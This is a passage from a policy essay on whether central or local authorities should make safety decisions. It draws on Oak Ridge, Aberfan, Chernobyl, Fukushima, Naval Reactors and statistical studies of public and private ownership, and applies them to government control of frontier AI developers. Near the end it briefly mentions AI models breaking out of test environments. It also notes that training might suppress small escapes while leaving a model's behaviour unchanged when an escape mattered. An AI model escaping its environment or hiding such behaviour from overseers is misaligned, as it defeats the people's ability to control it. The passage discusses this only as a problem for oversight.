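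Unlike a mine, a model can also be copied. When the government returned Centralia No. 5, it could no longer dig coal there. Officials could return a developer's offices and data centres but keep a copy of the weights, and run the model under conditions that the company had no part in setting. Closing a mine protects the people who work in it, but closing a data centre wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous model, because copies could run elsewhere.

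Some differences favour a government takeover. Krug was responsible for more than 2,500 mines, whereas there are only a few frontier developers. Senior officials could read each company's most serious test results themselves and meet the people who produced them. But each developer has many deployments, and officials would still depend on others to report what happened in most of them.

The staff would also have more power than the miners did. One young miner told Martin that he earned $13.05 a day underground, while the railways paid $8 or $9. He sometimes wanted to leave, but asked, "where'd I go?" A leading AI researcher could probably find another well-paid job, so a government that ignored the safety staff might lose them. The threat of resignations could protect a safety condition while the staff stayed. But if the people most worried about a model resigned, the government would still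 have the weights and fewer people who knew how to keep the model safe. Many of the people at risk would be outside the company, and they could not see the test results or refuse to go to work.

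## Coal and nuclear sites under state direction

Inspectors told the government about the dust at the Centralia mine, but officials left the mine open. At a wartime uranium plant in Tennessee, a Welsh coal mine and a Soviet power station, central authorities kept important facts from the workers or never turned them into a rule. At Fukushima in 2011, managers in Tokyo told the plant to stop cooling a reactor because they thought the prime minister had not yet approved the cooling. The US Navy's reactor programme is also highly centralised, but by its own account it has never had a reactor accident.

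| Case | What people at the site knew | What people at the centre knew | How the centre failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1944 | Where the uranium was and how they moved it | How little uranium can start a chain reaction in water | The army withheld the physics |
| Aberfan, 1966 | The waste heaps had slid before | Heaps had slid at other mines too | The Coal Board had no policy on them |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The state of the reactor, though their instruments were poor | The shutdown rods could briefly raise the power | Designers announced a limit on withdrawing rods, but nobody imposed it |
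| Fukushima, 2011 | Seawater was already flowing into Unit 1 | The prime minister was still asking about seawater | Company managers told the site to stop |

### Uranium and water at Oak Ridge

In 1944 the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The material becomes critical when enough of it is in one place that each atom that splits causes at least one more to split. Outside a bomb, this usually causes a burst of heat and radiation that can kill people nearby, not an atomic explosion.

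The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs. No public inquiry examined the danger at Oak Ridge. The best-known account is by the physicist Richard Feynman, in his chapter "Los Alamos from Below". RobertLovesPi's *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked* retells it. Feynman told the story decades later and enjoyed storytelling, so his dialogue may not be exact.

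By his account, officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They didn't know that water slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around large containers of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way.

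J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, then sent the 26-year-old Feynman, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 year old physicist may have saved Oak Ridge*. Feynman found that Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room but missed others on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stores that were each safe alone might be dangerous together. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it tested AI agents as if they were isolated, although they shared infrastructure.

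The army didn't want Feynman to explain the danger to the plant's staff. According to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, he gave his prepared reply that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety if he had to keep quiet. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and gave permission. Once the plant's engineers understood the physics, they could find places in their own pipes and tanks where uranium might collect, which a visiting physicist could easily have missed.

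The army had good reason to fear spies. George Koval, a Soviet agent, was a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, a job that let him visit much of the site. But the army only had to explain the hazard to the people who designed and ran the process, not to all of the more than 75,000 who worked there at its peak. Similarly, if a government classified an AI developer's test results, a power company using the model would need to know how the model fails, but not how to carry out every attack it is capable of.

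Explaining the physics didn't completely remove the danger. In 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12 and became critical. The accident exposed eight workers to radiation, but all of them survived.

### The waste heap above Aberfan

Britain nationalised its coal industry in 1947 and put the mines under the National Coal Board. At Merthyr Vale colliery in South Wales, workers piled mine waste into heaps, called tips, on the mountainside above the village of Aberfan. On 21 October 1966 part of tip no. 7 slid down the mountain and buried the primary school. Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal* gives the number of dead as 144, including 116 children.

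The tribunal of inquiry into the Aberfan disaster sat for 76 days and found that "blame for the disaster rests upon the National Coal Board". The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* sets out its main findings. The tip stood on springs marked on the Ordnance Survey map. Tips there had slid in 1944 and 1963, and the traces were easy to see. The board had no policy on tips, and its engineering experts had given local workers no guidance. The area's civil and mechanical engineers were feuding, and neither inspected the tip.

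People outside the mine had warned the board. In 1963 a borough council engineer wrote about the danger from slurry behind the school. The next year a local councillor said the tip could threaten the whole school if it moved, and in 1965 mothers petitioned about flooding. The board agreed to deal with blocked drains but hadn't done so by the time of the disaster. Most of these complaints were about water and slurry, so a manager could treat them as a drainage problem, but an engineer who understood tips would have known that water underneath might make one slide.

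Local knowledge alone wasn't enough at Aberfan, because a colliery manager might see only one slide in a career. The board could compare hundreds of tips. After a slide at another Welsh mine in 1965, the board's regional office sent out an old memorandum on the subject and asked for inspections. But the request did little good, because the board had no standard for a safe tip and the two responsible engineers weren't speaking to each other.

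The workers on the tip stopped when they saw danger. That morning they found that the top had sunk by several metres, and one of them walked down to report it because thieves had stolen the telephone cable. A manager told them to stop tipping and said they would choose a new site the following week. Stopping kept new waste off the tip but didn't remove the waste already on the mountain. The tribunal concluded that a working telephone wouldn't have saved the village, because the slide came too quickly.

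Public ownership didn't make the board candid. Petley (2016), in *The Aberfan tragedy*, finds the board's "belligerence" all the more remarkable because it was a government body. The board contested the blame for most of the inquiry and spent days denying that the 1963 slide had happened. It also objected to removing the remaining tips. The government eventually agreed to remove them but took £150,000 towards the cost from money the public had donated for the victims, and didn't repay it until 1997.

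Parliament passed a law on tip safety in 1969. Petley thinks the lack of a second Aberfan in Britain suggests that the tribunal's recommendations worked. He may be right, but the coal industry also shrank greatly, which left fewer tips to collapse.

### The delayed test at Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor began reducing its power for a test. They wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could generate enough electricity to run the cooling pumps briefly after a power cut. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10. The night shift took over at midnight and had to carry out a test that the day shift had expected to run. The reactor exploded at about 01:24. Around 30 people died within months, and the fallout spread over much of Europe.

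The controller put the demand for electricity ahead of the plant's schedule without knowing what the delay might do, but the evidence in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) makes that decision look like a weak explanation for the accident. The volume contains a revised assessment by the agency's safety advisers and the reports of two groups of Soviet experts.

Reactor operators control power with rods that absorb neutrons, and Chernobyl's rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The measured margin had fallen to 13.2 rods by 07:10, nearly seven hours before the controller called, but it recovered to 26 by the end of the delay. The serious loss of margin came after 00:28, when the power dropped almost to nothing, for reasons nobody has firmly established, and the crew pulled out rods to raise it again. They reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead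 of the planned 700. A calculation made after the accident put the margin just before the test at 8 rods.

The controller's request still did some harm. The IAEA's advisers thought the long run at half power was one reason the crew couldn't reach the planned level. The plant also ran for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling system disconnected. The advisers believed this didn't affect the accident, but saw it as a sign of the casual attitude to safety at the plant.

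A flaw in the rods was much more important. Each one had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, water filled the bottom of its channel. When they pushed it back in, the graphite displaced that water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. A command to shut down the reactor could therefore increase power in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds.

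For about half a minute after the test began, the instruments showed nothing that required the crew to step in. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that are still uncertain, and within seconds the power surged out of control. The advisers thought the movement of the rods was probably the decisive factor.

The designers had known about this effect since late 1983, when tests revealed it at a plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief design organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the limit never came into force, and apparently people forgot about it. The operators thought the 15-rod minimum was there to keep power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had explained that pulling out too many rods could make the shutdown system dangerous. To check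 whether they were meeting the minimum, they had to wait 10 to 15 minutes for a computer about 50 metres from the control desk.

Even the proposed limit was poor. One of the Soviet groups found that it would have let operators go as low as 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum. A central rule can do little good if its writers haven't worked out what it permits.

The crew also made serious mistakes. They ran the reactor with too few rods in the core and changed the test on the spot without stopping to think. The IAEA's advisers called those changes the most reprehensible part of the operators' conduct, although they withdrew several other accusations they had made in their 1986 report. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, also disputed parts of the revised version. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the theory that a high flow of cooling water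 had made the reactor unstable. A Soviet court had sent him to prison over the accident, so he had a strong interest in blaming the design.

Every reactor of this type had the same flaw, whether or not the controller called. The Soviet group described how an ordinary automatic reduction in power could produce similarly dangerous conditions about an hour later. If the rods had been sound, pressing the button would probably have shut the reactor down, though the advisers listed other design faults that might have caused a similar accident. The designers' failure to fix the rods, or explain them, therefore deserves much more of the blame than the delay.

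The demand for electricity had also influenced the design. The designers wrote that sudden shutdowns were unacceptable at plants supplying a large share of a grid, and they planned a full emergency shutdown only for a total loss of power. The Soviet group concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the power supply. No independent regulator was strong enough to overrule the designers.

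After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet state protected the reactor's designers. By 9 May 1986, a scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific manager, had written to the country's leaders that the design was at fault. But in August the Soviet delegation told the IAEA that the plant's staff had caused the accident by breaking rules.

### Seawater at Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out most of the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the private company TEPCO. By the next afternoon the site was running out of fresh water for Unit 1. Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, ordered his staff to pump in seawater, which would cool the fuel but ruin the reactor. A hydrogen explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, and the staff had to lay new ones.

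The government inquiry's interim findings, in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, differ from the popular account, in which the prime minister ordered Yoshida to stop pumping and he secretly disobeyed. The industry minister ordered TEPCO to inject seawater at about 17:55, and workers started at 19:04. Officials in the basement of the prime minister's office knew this by about 19:15, but nobody told Naoto Kan, the prime minister, on the fifth floor. Kan was asking whether seawater could restart a chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official and the company's liaison there, had told him there was time to decide because the repairs would take another hour or two.

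Takekuro then called Yoshida with Kan's questions, learned that the pumps were already running, and asked him to stop until the discussion was over. TEPCO's managers in Tokyo agreed that they couldn't continue without Kan's approval. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, Takekuro thought the pause would be short because he expected to win approval quickly.

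Yoshida was less confident that anyone would let him restart. He quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered a stop loudly enough for everyone on the videoconference to hear. Kan approved the use of seawater soon afterwards. At 20:20 Yoshida announced that pumping had resumed, though it had never stopped.

So the order came from company managers who were guessing what the prime minister wanted. The inquiry hadn't yet interviewed Kan when it wrote this account, but it found no sign that he had asked for a halt. Yoshida was right to continue, given what he knew, though it may have made little difference. Much of the fuel had probably melted already, and TEPCO later found that some of the water from the fire engines had leaked into other pipes.

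Workers had prepared a seawater line for Unit 3 by about 07:00 the next morning, when a TEPCO manager phoned from the prime minister's office and said that people there favoured using any remaining fresh water first. Yoshida took this suggestion as the government's wish and gave way. He sent workers to search for cisterns among radioactive debris and lay new hoses.

The change probably didn't delay the first water, because the pressure in the reactor was too high for the fire engines to inject water until about 09:10. But the fresh water ran out at 12:20, and seawater didn't start flowing until 13:12. Because Yoshida mistook an opinion for an instruction, workers received extra radiation and Unit 3 went without water for 52 minutes.

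The inquiry's final report examined how often this happened. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* concludes that Yoshida had usually already made the same decision as the prime minister's office, so the office's advice changed little. When they disagreed, he and TEPCO's headquarters gave the office's advice more weight. The people on the fifth floor had so little information that they learned of the Unit 1 explosion from television.

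The plant's own staff made a worse mistake. In the early hours of 13 March, operators at Unit 3 shut down a cooling system that they feared was about to fail, before confirming that another would work. The other system didn't work, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. Yoshida learned of the shutdown more than an hour later, and even then a section chief misheard the Japanese for "manually stopped" as "automatically stopped" and announced the wrong version to the whole emergency centre. Staff at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant had tested their alternatives before switching, which one employee there called "the very natural thing to do", according to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*.

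The central authority also considered people whom the company might neglect. On the night of 14 March, TEPCO's president asked ministers to accept a possible evacuation without making clear that essential staff would stay. Kan believed that the company wanted to abandon the plant, and he refused because abandoning it could have endangered a much wider area. He had misunderstood the plan, but he was right about the danger. He then set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices, which already had a video link to the site. Moving officials closer to the information was a better remedy than giving them more power over Yoshida.

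### How the US Navy controls its reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built up the US Naval Reactors programme from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. He held one post in the Navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology. His successors also hold two posts, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy. A presidential order of 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, makes the director responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal. It also gives the director direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy, and an eight-year term, which is long enough to see the results of earlier decisions.

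The director's engineers approve the reactor designs and operating procedures, so a captain can't change the manual to suit a busy schedule. The director also interviews the officers who want to run reactors, and those who pass spend about six months studying theory and another six at a training reactor. Rickover wanted operators to understand why a rule existed, whereas Chernobyl's operators never learned the reason for the 15-rod minimum.

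Resident representatives at the shipyards and laboratories see the work every day but report to the director, so a shipyard manager who is behind schedule can't silence them or block their promotion. Captains write to the director about problems with their reactors. Separate examiners board the ships, question the crews and watch them deal with simulated faults. This is close to what Hopkins recommended for dangerous industrial sites.

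The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 held up the Naval Reactors programme as an example to NASA. The board noted that the programme encouraged minority opinions and that if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves.

The Navy reports more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident, but its crews have sometimes broken the rules. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water for weeks and falsified the records, and in 2014 it discovered widespread cheating on exams at a training site.

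The reactor rules may have made the submarine *Thresher* less safe. It sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the flooding had shut down the reactor, leaving the ship without the power to drive itself to the surface. The restart procedure was slow because it was designed to protect the reactor, and the Navy later developed a faster one. Some military equipment also has a "battle short" setting, which keeps it running through faults that would normally switch it off. An AI developer could similarly prepare looser conditions for an emergency by testing them beforehand and deciding who may use them.

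Central military control alone doesn't explain the programme's record. The Soviet navy was at least as centralised and had several reactor accidents, including one on the submarine *K-19* in 1961 that killed members of the crew. The US Army ran its own small reactors, and one killed three operators in Idaho the same year. Naval Reactors differed in its training, long-serving technical leaders and inspectors' independence from the people they inspected.

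Naval Reactors also has advantages that an AI developer lacks. The Navy uses a few similar reactor designs for decades, so an officer can learn one thoroughly and headquarters can keep a record of its faults, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Naval Reactors understands the physics well enough to specify safe limits, while developers still can't reliably predict how a new model will behave. A government could copy the reporting lines quickly, but it would take much longer to acquire the knowledge that makes them useful.

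### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe. Critics said it couldn't do both honestly. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own scientists testified that they doubted its case for the emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress also acted because the oil crisis of 1973 had made politicians eager for an agency that would develop new sources of energy.

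The split left out most of the weapons plants. The Department of Energy, like its predecessor, produced nuclear material for bombs and also judged whether production was safe, largely in secret. Chernobyl drew attention to a reactor at Hanford in Washington State that also used graphite and lacked a full containment building, and the department shut it down in early 1987. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported that year that the department relied too heavily on its contractors for safety and needed outside oversight.

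In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members can inspect weapons plants, demand documents and recommend changes, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject each recommendation publicly. But the board can't close a plant or fine anyone. Congress let the secretary, who is also responsible for producing the weapons, decide whether to act. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to its sites and information, and Congress had to pass another law to protect that access.

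Japan kept nuclear regulation and promotion too close together until after the Fukushima accident. Its nuclear safety agency was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The country created a separate regulator in 2012.

Naval Reactors is an exception to this principle. It designs reactors, promotes their use and largely regulates itself, and Congress exempted it from oversight by the 1988 board. But the admirals who need a submarine at sea don't control the rules for its reactor, and the director isn't responsible for the submarine's mission. A state-owned AI developer could copy that separation, but an outside regulator would be safer, because Naval Reactors depends heavily on having a good director.

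### Why disasters are a biased sample

Suppose a central authority overrules its sites 1,000 times, causing 20 disasters and preventing 60. The 20 would lead to public inquiries. Most of the 60 would leave only some complaints about unnecessary interference. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that central orders are deadly, although they prevented three times as many disasters as they caused.

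After Aberfan, it was also easy to pick out the letter warning about the school, but managers receive many warnings that come to nothing. Investigators may also have limited information or interests to protect. In 1986, the IAEA's advisers relied on the Soviet delegation and largely blamed Chernobyl's operators. They put more weight on the reactor's design once they had seen better evidence.

These cases therefore can't show how often central control fails, or whether private owners do better. Known dangers can also go unexplained at a privately owned plant with an independent regulator, as happened before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In that accident, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut off cooling water. Much the same had happened eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had discussed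 the danger, but nobody explained it to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The case for explaining hazards to the people who handle them is least weakened by the bias, because it rests on a danger caught in time at Oak Ridge and on the Navy's long success as well as on disasters. There is also good reason for a central body to collect reports of rare failures from many sites and turn them into rules, with someone responsible for seeing that each rule takes effect. Naval Reactors does this routinely, but the coal board and the Soviet designers didn't, although both had some of the necessary information. The case for a separate regulator is somewhat weaker, because Three Mile Island had one when its accident happened and Naval Reactors has mostly succeeded without one.

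Yoshida's disobedience is a poor basis for a general rule. He was right about the seawater at Unit 1, but his operators made a mistake when they shut down the cooling at Unit 3, and nobody can know in advance which local decisions will turn out well. The government and TEPCO could have agreed before any accident that a superintendent may use seawater without asking Tokyo, so that Yoshida would not have had to disobey an order.

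## Statistical comparisons of public, private, central and local control

Several researchers have avoided the bias of disaster inquiries by comparing large numbers of power plants, water utilities, reactors, coal mines and railway accidents. Their results seem to suggest that a national government should regulate dangerous sites but let someone else own them. The evidence is stronger for national regulation than for leaving ownership to others.

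Owning a site is different from regulating it, though people often confuse the two. An owner appoints the managers and takes the income, while a regulator sets safety rules, inspects the site and punishes violations. A government can do both, so if accidents rise after it takes over a site, the cause could be a worse owner or a weaker regulator.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private sites under the same American environmental laws. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) follows American reactors that changed owners, and *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) follows a whole railway network through privatisation. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) studies Chinese mines as the central government handed control to the provinces and later took back safety supervision.

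| Study | Sites and years | Owner | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | US power plants and hospitals, 2000–2011; water utilities, 2010–2013 | Private firms or public agencies, mostly local ones | Same federal rules for all, with states doing much of the enforcement |
| Hausman | US reactors, before and after sales around 2001 | Private before and after | Same federal regulator |
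| Evans | British railways, 1967–2003 | The state, then about 100 separate organisations from 1994 | A national inspectorate, with new rules from 1994 |
| Jia and Nie | Large state-owned Chinese coal mines, 1995–2005 | The state throughout, but provinces took over management in 1998 | Central government, then provinces (1998–2000), then central government |

### Public and private sites under the same rules

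Konisky and Teodoro used government records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act, and on 4,277 water utilities that each serve at least 10,000 people. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities were public. Their statistical model adjusted for the state, the year, each site's size or type, its past violations and inspections or penalties, and income and poverty in the surrounding county.

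| Outcome | Average for all sites | Public sites compared with similar private ones | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | 11% of sites | 15% higher odds | 0% to 32% higher |
| Serious, often persistent breach of air rules | 5% of sites | 28% higher odds | 12% to 47% higher |
| Health violations by a water utility | 0.15 a year | 62% more | 25% to 109% more |
| Missed water tests, reports or public notices | 0.69 a year | 73% more | 40% to 115% more |

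These percentages and ranges follow from the coefficients and standard errors in the paper, which itself reports smaller gaps. For example, it reports a 14% gap in health violations because it divides the extra violations at a typical utility, which has very few violations, by the much higher average for all utilities.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to the different pressures on managers. A private utility that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a city water department has to persuade politicians to raise bills. Fines also work less well against an agency, because the public pays them, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot credibly threaten to put the Navy out of business. Public owners can also ask for exemptions. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico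 Dam, it got Congress to exempt the dam.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public sites is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 20% less likely than private ones to pay a financial penalty, but about equally likely to receive some sanction. Public water utilities were three percentage points less likely to face formal action, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still count it as support because they had records for nearly every utility. That seems too generous, since a few more years of records could have reversed such a small difference.

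The strongest alternative explanation for the violations is that public agencies have harder jobs. Investors can avoid a town with old pipes and poor customers, but someone still has to supply its water. The county figures capture some of this difference but not the condition of the pipes or the utility's finances. The study also compares different sites instead of following the same sites as they change owners. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter to the analysis, the gap between public and private sites was no longer statistically significant.

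An earlier study of water utilities, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008), concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's results contain several differences and broadly agree with their own findings.

### Reactors and railways with new owners

Following the same sites through a sale avoids some of these problems. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that almost half of America's 103 reactors changed owners when states deregulated their electricity markets. Hausman compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at unsold reactors over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of nationwide trends and any fixed difference between the two groups.

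Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure among workers and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

Karney (2019) makes clear in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* that the sellers were investor-owned utilities, so this was not a comparison of state and private ownership. The sales mainly changed how the owner made money. A price-regulated utility could recover its costs from customers even if a reactor ran badly. The new owners sold power at market prices, so every day of an unplanned shutdown cost them profit. Hausman thinks this gave them a reason to improve maintenance.

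But the safety gain may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected what it considered errors in the data and methods of research on initiating events. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to the criticisms. Even if the gain is real, it may have come from the experience of companies that ran many reactors, because the sales also concentrated the industry, and three companies came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity. The safest conclusion is that the sales didn't visibly make the reactors more dangerous.

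Hausman says this result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. An owner with limited liability wouldn't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, so the profit motive alone is too weak to ensure safety. It would be even weaker at a plant about to close permanently, where a repair might never pay for itself.

An AI developer has a similar incentive when a fault can take its product off sale, as happened to Fable for 19 days. The incentive is weaker for accidents in internal tests. OpenAI paused some training because of the attack on Hugging Face but kept its existing products on sale.

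British Rail did belong to the state, so its privatisation is a more direct test of ownership. Evans examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per train-kilometre had fallen throughout British Rail's last 27 years, and he extended those trends past 1994 to estimate what would have happened without privatisation. The privatised railway had fewer accidents of every class than he estimated.

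The exception was deaths in collisions and derailments, which were higher than expected because of one crash, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports Evans's estimate that about 150 people probably survived who would have died if the old trends had continued. It also quotes the rail analyst Christian Wolmar, who said the sell-off had contributed to crashes. Both could be right, since breaking up the railway might have caused a few severe accidents while other changes prevented many smaller ones.

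Evans's estimate assumes that British Rail would have continued to improve at its existing trend, but it might have improved faster, for example by installing the same new safety equipment. New safety rules also took effect in 1994, so it is hard to separate the effect of private ownership from that of regulation. Evans concludes only that there is no evidence that privatisation made the railway less safe. In a later international review for a research centre of the OECD and the International Transport Forum, he found few relevant studies and no support for the idea that rail restructuring had harmed safety.

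The railway's later record is even better, but it provides little evidence about private ownership. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. Throughout those years the track belonged to Network Rail, a company without shareholders that replaced the private owner in 2002 and that statisticians have classed as public sector since 2014. The run ended three months after Evans published, when a derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland killed three people.

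### Chinese mines under provincial and central supervision

Jia and Nie studied a change in who supervised Chinese coal mines. In March 1998 the Chinese government gave provinces the management of its most important state-owned mines, and in February 2001 it set up a national agency that took back safety supervision. Reported death rates were higher between those two dates.

Their explanation is collusion. A mine can produce more coal by ignoring gas alarms or digging where there is no proper drainage, but only if local officials allow it. Those officials share in the tax revenue and may also take bribes. An earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), describes a mine in Henan where gas had been above the limit for 22 hours before an explosion killed 32 miners.

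The draft also compares provinces with each other, because every province changed at the same time in 1998 and something else that year might explain a before-and-after difference. Each province had a vice-governor in charge of industrial safety, and Jia and Nie collected the biographies of all 71 who served between 1995 and 2005. They reasoned that officials and mine managers have to trust each other to make a corrupt deal, and that this trust is easier to build when the official comes from the province. During the decentralised years, death rates were about 100% higher in provinces with a native vice-governor.

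The draft finds no sign that the government appointed natives to provinces that were already more dangerous, which is the main alternative explanation for this gap. It also finds no earlier difference in trend. Higher production doesn't explain the deaths either, because death rates tended to be lower where production was higher. But the 100% figure comes from a draft, and the published article describes the link between decentralisation and deaths as a correlation.

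The true death rate under provincial control may have been even higher than recorded, because local officials who collude with a mine have reason to hide its accidents.

Central supervision didn't end the collusion. In July 2001, five months after the reform, local officials in Guangxi helped a mine owner hide a flood that had killed 81 miners. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* reports that in the first nine months of 2006, prosecutors charged seven senior officials of the coal mine safety administrations in Shanxi province with corruption. *Bone and Blood*, by the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, describes many new safety laws that ran into a "tangled web of collusion" between owners and local officials.

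Local officials can respond to better incentives too. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, found that a Chinese city's deaths in mine disasters were positively correlated with those of other cities in its province, but not with those of nearby cities across the provincial border. They attribute this to competition between officials whose superiors compare them with one another. If so, a central authority can influence local supervisors without replacing them. But such comparisons could also let officials relax when rival cities are doing badly.

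### Regulating a site without owning it

Together, the studies seem to support central regulation of sites that the government doesn't own. Public owners broke more rules than private ones, new private owners of reactors and railways did no visible harm under national regulators, and Chinese miners died more often when provinces were in charge.

The Chinese study, the only one of the four that compares central with local regulation, only partly supports that conclusion. Before 1998 the central government both managed and supervised the mines, and Jia and Nie count those years as part of the safer, centralised period. Their results therefore can't show that central supervision works only when someone else runs the mines. British Rail's record also weakens the case against national ownership, because the railway became steadily safer under the state.

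Konisky and Teodoro's results are the best evidence against public ownership, but most of their public owners were local governments. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local bodies and only 15 to federal ones. Federal sites also broke the rules more often, but the records of 137 federal power plants, hospitals and water utilities are a poor guide to how a national government would run an AI company. American environmental law is only loosely "central regulation", because the federal government sets the standards but state officials do much of the inspecting and punishing.

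There is better evidence for keeping the regulator separate from anyone who profits from the site's output. Chinese provinces gained revenue from the mines they were supposed to police. Ties between companies and officials seem dangerous even when the company is private. Dawn (2015) reports Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang's finding that workers in Chinese firms with politically well-connected executives died at five times the rate of workers in comparable firms.

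A national government that owned a frontier developer would be in the same position as the provinces, because it would both want the models and judge whether they were safe. China's central government could take supervision away from the provinces, but the US federal government has no government above it, so Congress would have to create a separate regulator, as it did for nuclear power in 1974. The record of public water utilities suggests that fines wouldn't be enough. A power to stop a deployment might work better, provided that the government couldn't exempt itself.

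Close regulation may also help when ownership stays private. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, after adjusting for many other differences. States that took part in the licensing process may have added to the scrutiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in state participation was associated with a 9% longer wait for a licence. Alternatively, reactors with long reviews may have differed in some other way, for example because their owners had more time to fix construction faults. If the scrutiny itself helped, this would be a case of local governments making a central regulator more careful.

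### Rare disasters and new technology

None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe, because severe accidents are too rare. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90%. If a change of ownership doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 82%, so a decade without an accident would be almost no evidence of whether the risk had changed. Hausman had to use fires and unplanned shutdowns instead, assuming that they rise and fall with the risk of a disaster. That assumption would fail if, for example, an owner prevented costly small faults but neglected a backup system that matters only once in a century.

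There are only a few frontier developers, each with a few years of history, so a clean record would be even less informative. Small incidents, such as models breaking out of test environments, happen often enough to count. But a developer might train a model to stop making small escapes without changing how it would behave when an escape mattered.

The studies also cover ordinary government under established rules. The reactor sales and the Chinese reforms took effect over years, and nobody had to decide within hours whether to loosen or tighten a safety condition. Whether a water utility has broken a rule depends on the contamination limit the rule sets. Fable's conditions changed within months, so it would be hard to tell whether a rise in violations came from worse conduct or stricter conditions.

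Another problem is that most of these measures depend on someone admitting or discovering a fault. In a study of French nuclear stations, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring didn't change how carefully managers ran the reactors but did make them follow the reporting rules more closely. A station under closer watch could therefore look less safe than one that reported less. If a government took over an AI developer and classified its incidents, the developer would look safer because fewer accidents were known, without any real improvement in safety.

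## Plans for a national or international AI project and what they do with local safety decisions

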